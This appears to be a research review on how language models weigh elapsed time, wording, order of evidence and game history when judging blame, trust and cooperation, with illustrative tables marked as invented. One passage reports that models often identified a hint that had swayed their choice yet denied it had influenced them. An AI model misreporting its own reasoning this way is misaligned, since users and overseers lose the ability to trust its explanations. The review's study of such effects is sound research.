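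Another remark, in which the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, the narrator had questioned an anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" was added, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The unrepentant version of Daniel's story contains a similar sentence, so its blame ratings may start higher than those of the other versions and require more room at the top of the scale.

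### Verdict first or reasons first

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. A second version reversed that order, and a third moved the instructions into the system prompt. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, pairs of these versions agreed on average only 67.6 per cent of the time.

On the unedited posts in that sample, asking models to give their reasons first flipped 22.8 per cent of verdicts, ranging from 13 per cent for Claude to 30 per cent for Qwen. It also produced more verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. Moving the instructions flipped a similar share overall, but 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

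Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story, but their sample makes this hard to establish. They chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, whereas for more than half the posts in the full collection the verdict was that the other party was at fault, which is the most stable verdict. Their sample therefore had an unusually large share of posts whose verdicts change easily, and an ordinary mix would probably have produced fewer flips.

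Reasoning made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent across protocols. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three protocols on 67.8 per cent of posts without extended reasoning and 69.2 per cent with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model did so on 58.6 per cent of posts and its reasoning model on 61.3 per cent.

The largest change came from removing the request for a verdict. When the prompt contained only the post, the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and many replies gave only advice. The exact figures are uncertain because another model sorted the replies into verdicts, and its labels matched human raters' only about half the time. Still, a discount curve measured by asking directly about blame may poorly predict the replies users get when they describe an old offence and ask for advice.

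### Evidence in a different order

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of details in criminal cases affects ratings of guilt. They used six simplified real Polish cases, each with one passage pointing to guilt and another pointing to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each passage. Each model completed 720 trials. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 120 lawyers and laypeople.

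| Judge | When it rated guilt | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | At the end only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | After each passage | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | At the end only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | After each passage | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | At the end only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | After each passage | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

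In every row, the incriminating passage counted for more when it came last. When the models gave one rating at the end, the difference was equivalent to about 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale for GPT-4o and less than 3 for GPT-5.2. Models released since then may be even less affected by order.

Asking for a rating halfway through also raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders. It raised GPT-5.2's mainly when the incriminating passage came last, which increased that model's order effect to nearly 7 points out of 100, more than the 5-point margin in the earlier equivalence test.

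Bessis and colleagues tried to remove the order effect by changing the instructions, but none of their three prompts removed it in either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to reason carefully, and the third to reason carefully and be ready to justify its rating with details from the case. The second prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about 0.3 points on the 10-point scale, but most of the effect remained. The third roughly doubled the order effect in GPT-5.2. The models still had to answer with only a number, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they wrote out their reasoning first.

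If a model treats "twenty years ago" as a mitigating detail, putting it at the end of Daniel's story might produce a larger discount than putting it at the beginning, even though the story contains no conflicting evidence about whether he forged the receipts. Nobody seems to have tested this. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds irrelevant details to items from three moral benchmarks but does not vary where the details appear.

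The halfway ratings are another reason not to ask about blame twice in one conversation, once before revealing that the fraud is twenty years old and once after.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Running many stories through one conversation is cheaper than opening a new one each time. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects yes-or-no judgments about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Twelve models answered each question either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

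Across 84,088 responses, a model's most common answer after a history of earlier answers differed from its most common answer in a fresh conversation in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. The effect, measured in standard deviations, was about twice as large for questions that a model had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations.

Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts make later ones more likely to match, and that a run of "no" has a stronger effect than a run of "yes". The paper's figures cast doubt on the direction of the effect. Temkit defines the score for mostly-"no" histories as the change in the probability of "no", so the average score of −0.113 would mean that "no" became less likely. This reading fits a separate test on the code questions, in which GPT-4.1 Nano opened with "yes" about 13 per cent of the time in a fresh conversation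 and more often after histories of both kinds. Any history may have made "yes" more likely, whatever the earlier answers were.

The 15.3 per cent figure doesn't depend on the direction, so Temkit's main recommendation, to use a fresh conversation for each item, still makes sense. Mixing the order is a weaker remedy. When three models judged 21 items in one conversation, their answers still shifted clearly even though items that should get "yes" alternated with items that should get "no".

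None of these questions concerned blame or asked for a rating. For Daniel, the risk is greatest if the researcher goes through the dates in order. The thirty-two-year story would then always follow six or seven ratings of more recent versions, and its rating could differ for that reason alone. The size of this effect is unknown.

### Small changes that matter

The experiments above show models changing their judgments when the facts stay the same. Models can also fail to react when the facts change.

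Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in 30 short scenarios to alter their meaning substantially. On the study's −4 to +4 scale, people rated someone who campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and someone who campaigned to release *rightfully* convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and the model's by 0.42.

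One pair of scenarios differed only in whether someone left their children alone in a car on a hot day for two hours or two seconds. With the shorter time, people's average rating rose from −3.35 to −1.87, while GPT-4o mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.65. A model that barely distinguishes two seconds from two hours could also miss the difference between one year and twenty. But GPT-4o mini is small and old, and some of the reworded scenarios were absurd (one involved an elderly mosquito), so this result is a reason to check newer models, not evidence that they have the same fault.

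A model could react too much to how a case is told and too little to its facts. For example, its blame rating might fall by 8 points when Daniel tells his own story but by only 2 when the fraud is moved back eighteen years. Averaging many runs would not reveal this, because both shifts could be the same in every run.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for legal judgments. The invariance score is how often the answer stays the same after a change that should not alter the verdict. The change-alignment score is how often the answer differs after a change that should alter it. As defined in the main text, the second score counts any difference, even one in the wrong direction, so a model that answered at random could do well on it. A discounting experiment should also record whether blame or trust moved up or down, and by how much.

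Chen and colleagues treat the order of the facts as irrelevant and repeat offending as relevant. Elapsed time could be either, since it is irrelevant to blame on Clarke's view but matters to trust when someone is known to have been honest for years. The researcher therefore has to decide for each question, before seeing the results, whether a flat curve would count as a success.

A model that judges a recent offence as people do may still discount older offences differently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which they could either keep or break a moral rule. Other versions of the dilemmas spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the person in need a relative. Most of the shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people,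 making the person in need a relative had the largest effect, whereas most models responded most to the stated benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did when the dilemmas changed.

Sauter and Schirmer's method is useful for studying the effect of time. They asked each question in three forms, with the two options in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times. They averaged those 60 answers before measuring any shift, so that no single wording could determine the result.

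### A grid for elapsed time

A researcher can do something similar for Daniel by varying four features of the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested any of them together with elapsed time.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the interval | "Two years ago, Daniel claimed £600 …" | "Daniel claimed £600 … This was two years ago." |
| Point of view | "Daniel claimed £600 …" | "I claimed £600 …" |
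| Order of the answer | Rating, then reasons | Reasons, then rating |
| Loaded wording | "two years ago" | "only two years ago" |

Together they make 16 versions. The word "only" is different from the other features because it tells the model how to regard the interval, so it is better to test it separately. That leaves eight neutral versions, each of which the researcher runs at two years and at twenty. With invented blame ratings, averaged over many stories, the results might look like this:

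| Interval | Point of view | Answer | 2 years | 20 years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before offence | Third person | Rating first | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Before offence | Third person | Reasons first | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| Before offence | First person | Rating first | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Before offence | First person | Reasons first | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| After offence | Third person | Rating first | 76 | 58 | 18 |
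| After offence | Third person | Reasons first | 71 | 57 | 14 |
| After offence | First person | Rating first | 69 | 53 | 16 |
| After offence | First person | Reasons first | 64 | 54 | 10 |

The average fall between two and twenty years is 12 points. The two-year ratings alone range from 64 to 78, a spread of 14 points, so for anyone who compares different versions, the wording matters more than the eighteen years do. Comparing the highest two-year rating with the lowest twenty-year rating would give a fall of 25 points, while comparing the lowest two-year rating with the highest twenty-year rating would give a rise of 2. Two research teams that used different prompts and tested one date each could reach opposite conclusions.

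However, blame falls over time in every version, by 6 to 18 points depending on the prompt. This variation in the fall matters more than differences in the starting level, because a level that is equally high at both dates doesn't create a discount.

The grid also shows which features affect the discount. The average fall is 14.5 points when the interval is mentioned after the offence and 9.5 when it is mentioned before. It is 14 points when the model gives its rating before its reasons and 10 when it gives the reasons first. Point of view has a large effect on the two-year ratings, which average about 74 in the third person and 67 in the first. It has a smaller effect on the fall, which averages 13.5 points in the third person and 10.5 in the first. With real data, the researcher should calculate the error of each difference across stories, as above, before interpreting it.

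### Testing "only two years"

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) offers a good method for testing the effect of loaded wording. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, choices such as which of two groups of people to save. They ran each choice without a hint, with a hint favouring one option, and with a matching hint favouring the other. Across three sets of questions, the hints moved choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points. Running the same prompts again without a hint moved them by only 1 to 2.5 points.

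Using both hints matters because their effects aren't always equal and opposite. In about 40 per cent of cases where a model had no clear preference between two groups, one hint worked significantly better than the other. Some hints backfired. Without reasoning, about three quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 in two of the three sets went against the hint. Reasoning made most models less responsive to hints such as a user's stated preference, but more responsive to examples of earlier choices.

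For Daniel, the matching phrases could be "only two years ago" and "a full two years ago". Suppose the plain version gets a blame rating of 70, "only" raises it to 77 and "a full" lowers it to 66. The researcher can then compare these shifts with the model's discount curve. If blame falls by 4 points between two years and four, "a full" has the same effect as two more years. If "only" lowers the rating instead, the model may be treating the word as an attempt to make the offence seem recent and compensating for it.

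As with date labels, the model's own account can't replace this comparison. In 78 per cent of answers to follow-up questions about choices where a hint had backfired, the models identified the hint but denied that it had affected them.

### Reporting the effect of time against the spread

A single average would hide most of what the grid measures. A fuller report of the invented results would be:

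Across eight versions of the prompt, blame fell by an average of 12 points as the time since the misconduct increased from two to twenty years. The drop ranged from 6 to 18 points. Rerunning an unchanged prompt moved the average rating by 1 point.

The last sentence gives the noise floor, measured by comparing two full-sized batches of the same two-year stories. The eight falls in blame should also be listed individually. If blame fell in some versions and rose in others, the conclusion should be that the effect of time depends on the prompt.

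For decisions, the researcher should report the net change alongside the flip rate, because the flip rate ignores direction. Suppose that the sports club has 100 candidates for treasurer, each with a past offence. Moving the offences from two years ago to twenty changes 15 decisions from rejection to appointment and 3 from appointment to rejection. Switching from third person to first changes 9 decisions each way. Both flip rates are 18 per cent, but only the extra years change the total number of appointments, which rises by 12. The flip rate still matters for individual candidates, since 18 in 100 would get a different decision depending on whether the account was in the first or third person.

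## Old betrayals in repeated games between models

A model loses nothing by giving a lenient blame rating, but in a repeated game it may lose points if it keeps cooperating with a partner who has betrayed it. Its moves therefore show how far it relies on that partner. The record of past rounds serves the same purpose as Daniel's file.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had models play it for these points:

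| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 200 each | Player 0, partner 300 |
| Player defects | Player 300, partner 0 | 100 each |

Defecting earns 100 points more than cooperating in any round, whatever the partner does. But the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts about 100 rounds on average. If both players always cooperate, each earns about 20,000 points. If one always defects and the other responds by defecting from the second round on, the first defector gets 300 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, or about 10,200 in total.

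In the usual trust game, one player sends money to another, the money grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. Liu and colleagues simplified this so that each player makes one choice. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 20 and the other gets nothing.

Time in these games means the number of rounds since a betrayal, and some well-known strategies amount to discount curves. A "grim" player answers one defection with defection for the rest of the game, which is a flat curve. A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move, so the weight of a betrayal drops to zero after one round. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, played like the grim player. Once its partner defected, it defected permanently, even if the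 partner went back to cooperating.

### More history, less cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in four games. Besides the two above, they used a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted them to maximise their long-run total, reason before each move, and consult a list of the latest 0 to 80 rounds.

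In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. The trust game showed the most decline, and the prisoner's dilemma showed little. In the prisoner's dilemma, five models almost always cooperated at every history length from 1 round up, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92 to 21 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 97 to 85. The last column of the table comes from a further test of only five models, described below.

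| Cooperation in the trust game (%) | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | 80 rounds, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 32 | 10 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 21 | 2 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 39 | 35 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 33 | 7 | 97 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 58 | 7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98 | 90 | 98 | – |

History length measures how many past rounds a model sees, not how long ago a betrayal happened, so an effect of history length doesn't establish that models hold grudges. If the prompt shows the last 20 rounds, a betrayal can influence the model for 20 rounds and then disappears from the prompt. The researcher chose that cutoff, so the disappearance isn't evidence that the model has forgiven the betrayal. A longer history also contains more defections, including the model's own retaliation, so one early betrayal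 can lead to dozens of recorded defections.

Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same model, one that saw 2 rounds of history and one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-history copy cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. In Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the long-history copy 4 per cent. But the short-history copy was always player 1, whose payoffs differ from player 2's, and this may explain part of the gap. All players have the same role in the public goods game, and the results were mixed. When one short-history copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-history copies, it contributed 38 per cent of the time and they contributed 5 per cent. With Llama-4-Scout, the gap was under 1 percentage point, and the mixed group cooperated more than a group of only short-history copies.

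A longer memory can also make a model more cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 began defecting within about ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. It returned to full cooperation after round 50 when it was given the full record, but kept defecting when it was given only the latest ten rounds. Models also differ enormously in how often they cooperate. Of the 25 models Affonso (2026) tested in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, at 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano least often, at 1.5 per cent. OpenAI's models became much less cooperative over four generations, while Google's became more so. Results from seven open models are therefore a poor guide to how current commercial models would behave.

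### Replacing the old rounds

To test whether a prompt's length alone reduces cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation rose in all five models, as the last column of the table shows, so the content of the history matters and length alone can't explain the decline.

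The invented rounds removed old betrayals, but they also gave the partner a long good record, which is different from a bad record that has aged. Gemma cooperated 51 per cent of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and 84 per cent when 78 invented cooperative rounds came before them.

Liu and colleagues then varied how many of the latest rounds were real. With 40 invented rounds of perfect cooperation followed by 40 real ones, Gemma's cooperation rate was 11 per cent, almost the same as with no invented rounds. That looks like discounting of older good conduct, but nobody tested the reverse order, with the invented rounds most recent. The real rounds also came from the game in progress, so any drop in cooperation entered the history and lowered cooperation on the next move.

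Another variant used the traveler's dilemma and filled the older rounds with a mixture of full cooperation and full defection. When only the latest two rounds were real, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time if every invented round was cooperative, but 3 per cent if the invented rounds were mixed. Mistral-7B fell from 52 to 29 per cent, while the two Llama models stayed at about 100. Defections from at least three rounds back can therefore still affect how some models play. But both players defected together in those invented rounds, so neither had wronged the other.

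### Moving one betrayal further back

*The Memory Curse* has no condition that moves a single betrayal further back while keeping the length of the record fixed. A researcher could test this by writing an 80-round record of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players always cooperate, except that the partner defects once, either 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 rounds before the end. The model then makes one move, in round 81. Because the record is written in advance, the model's retaliation can't add further defections to it.

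The arithmetic that complicates Daniel's age returns here:

> length of record = rounds before the betrayal + 1 + rounds since

When the record has a fixed length, an older betrayal also has fewer cooperative rounds before it. A betrayal 64 rounds back follows only 16 rounds of cooperation, early enough to spoil a first impression, while one in the latest round follows 79. A second series should therefore keep the number of rounds before the betrayal constant and lengthen the record by adding rounds after it.

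*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives a useful benchmark for the fixed-length series. It models a player who assumes that the partner is either cooperative or hostile throughout, and that either type sometimes makes the wrong move by accident. If both types are equally likely at the start, this player forgives as long as defections make up less than half of the record. Only the number of defections matters, so a single defection in 80 rounds should have the same effect on trust wherever it falls, giving a flat curve. A model whose trust depends on the betrayal's position might be allowing for a change in the partner, or it might just give more weight to whatever comes last in the prompt, as GPT-4o did with incriminating evidence.

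The closest experiment to this one is in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026). Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate play 11 games in which they must pool the answers to four puzzles to escape. A player can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, so fewer checks suggest more trust. The scripted teammate gives two wrong answers, one each in games 1 and 2, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. The table shows the share of the models' checks in games 9 to 11 that were on that teammate, which had by then been reliable for at least three games.

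| Checks aimed at the teammate (%) | Wrong in games 1 and 2 | Wrong in games 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 43 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini were more suspicious after the recent failures, as expected if they discount older failures. Claude Opus 4.6 was more suspicious after the old ones, perhaps because those came first. There were only ten runs of each schedule, so these differences could easily be partly due to chance.

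Chen's main conclusion is that failures close together do more damage than the same number spread apart. Over the whole run, this holds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate after failures in games 1 and 2 and 24 per cent after failures in games 1 and 5. It doesn't hold consistently for Opus, which aimed more of its checks at the teammate after the spread failures (37 per cent) than after adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 (27 per cent). The failures were also wrong answers to sums, which are lapses of competence, not betrayals.

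*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) did test a single deliberate betrayal, by having a model's partner defect in round 6 and make a concession in round 7. The model retaliated and then went straight back to cooperating. Because the partner made amends at once, the experiment provides evidence about repair but little evidence of what time alone would have done.

### Whether a bad reputation excuses a refusal to help

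In these games, the model judging a betrayal is also its victim. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, made models bystanders, which is closer to judging Daniel. They gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person gives something up to help another or refuses to. They told the model whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation, and the model then assigned a reputation to the potential helper.

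Apart from Llama 2 7B, the models agreed about people in good standing: helping them is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed about people with a bad reputation. Game theorists have names for the four consistent rules:

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

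Most models fell between image score, under which any refusal to help is bad, and simple standing. They approved of helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing to help one was excusable. In most model families, newer and larger versions were more likely to excuse it. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could influence others and that the aim was to maximise cooperation, those models moved towards image score.

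The bad reputation in these scenes has no date. A researcher could add one by saying that the person in need cheated a neighbour either last week or twenty years ago, then asking the model whether it is acceptable to refuse him help now. If the model accepts the refusal only when the offence is recent, it gives the older offence less weight. This test has no points at stake and no future rounds, which removes two of the complications in *The Memory Curse*.

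### Forgiving words and cautious moves

Researchers can also try to make a model more forgiving by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They recorded its activations as it answered 50 questions, once under instructions to be forgiving and once under instructions to hold grudges. They subtracted the average for the grudging answers from the average for the forgiving ones to get a direction, then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it played games against someone who had wronged it.

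The model's language became more forgiving in every game, according to ratings by GPT-4.1-mini, but its decisions became less forgiving in the trust game, in a game where it could pay to punish, and in one where it chose a partner. In the trust game, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent about $30 of its $100.

This may be consistent, since someone can forgive a cheat and still lend him only a little. But Sun and Zhang defined forgiveness to include a willingness to restore trust, and by that definition the steering did not make the model's behavior more forgiving. The result comes from one small model in one-off scenarios, and strong steering makes answers less coherent. It is still a good reason to ask the model for a decision about Daniel as well as a rating.

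In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave models the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. In one condition, the models also saw the result of one earlier round and who had apologised after it. This history affected Claude Opus 4.8 most. After betraying a cooperative partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but 23 per cent if only Claude had. Gemini 3.1 Pro's apologies barely depended on who had apologised before.

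The earlier round also affected play. When a partner had just betrayed Mistral Large 3 and the prompt showed no earlier round, both copies defected next in all 30 trials, even though both had apologised. When the prompt did show an earlier round, both cooperated next in 103 of 480 trials, and in nearly all of those 103 they had also both cooperated in the earlier round. Earlier cooperation can therefore soften the reaction to a new betrayal. Since the history never went back more than one extra round, the experiment can't show how quickly the effect of an old betrayal fades.

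### Fear, imitation and blame

A model that defects against a partner that once betrayed it may be avoiding the loss from another expected betrayal, without judging what the partner deserves. Liu and colleagues encouraged this calculation by prompting the models to seek the highest long-run total. Their analysis of the models' reasoning also shows little sign of growing resentment. As the history lengthened, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, while ones such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer.

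Training Mistral-7B on reasoning about the future raised its cooperation in the trust game from 35 to 100 per cent with 80 rounds in view. This would fit a model that cooperates because it expects to gain, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models tend to continue patterns, and a list of 80 defections is a strong pattern. In round 500 of one public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning consisted only of a copy of the previous round's result, and it then made the same move. Reasoning didn't always prevent the decline. Averaged over all 28 combinations with 80 rounds in view, models cooperated 50 per cent of the time when they reasoned first and 60 per cent when they gave only a move.

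Announcing that the current round is the last removes the threat of future losses, but it also removes the main reason to cooperate. Affonso found that Google's newest models always defected once punishment was impossible, so their moves could not show whether they treated an old betrayal differently from a recent one. A better test would let the model give up a few points in the last round to make its partner lose more. Doing so can't protect the model or earn it anything later, and the record contains no earlier examples to copy. If the model gives up fewer points when the betrayal is older, a decline in blame becomes a more plausible explanation.

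Even then, rounds would not convert into years. Each round gives the partner a new opportunity to betray someone, and the record shows whether it did. A run of rounds without betrayal is therefore a very pure form of clean time, and is more relevant to trust than to blame. If Daniel has not filled in an expense form since the fraud, his twenty years contain no equivalent of a round. Rounds also lack the changes that years can bring. Between round 3 and round 80, nobody grows up, loses a job or has time to regret anything, and the partner is the same model with the same instructions.
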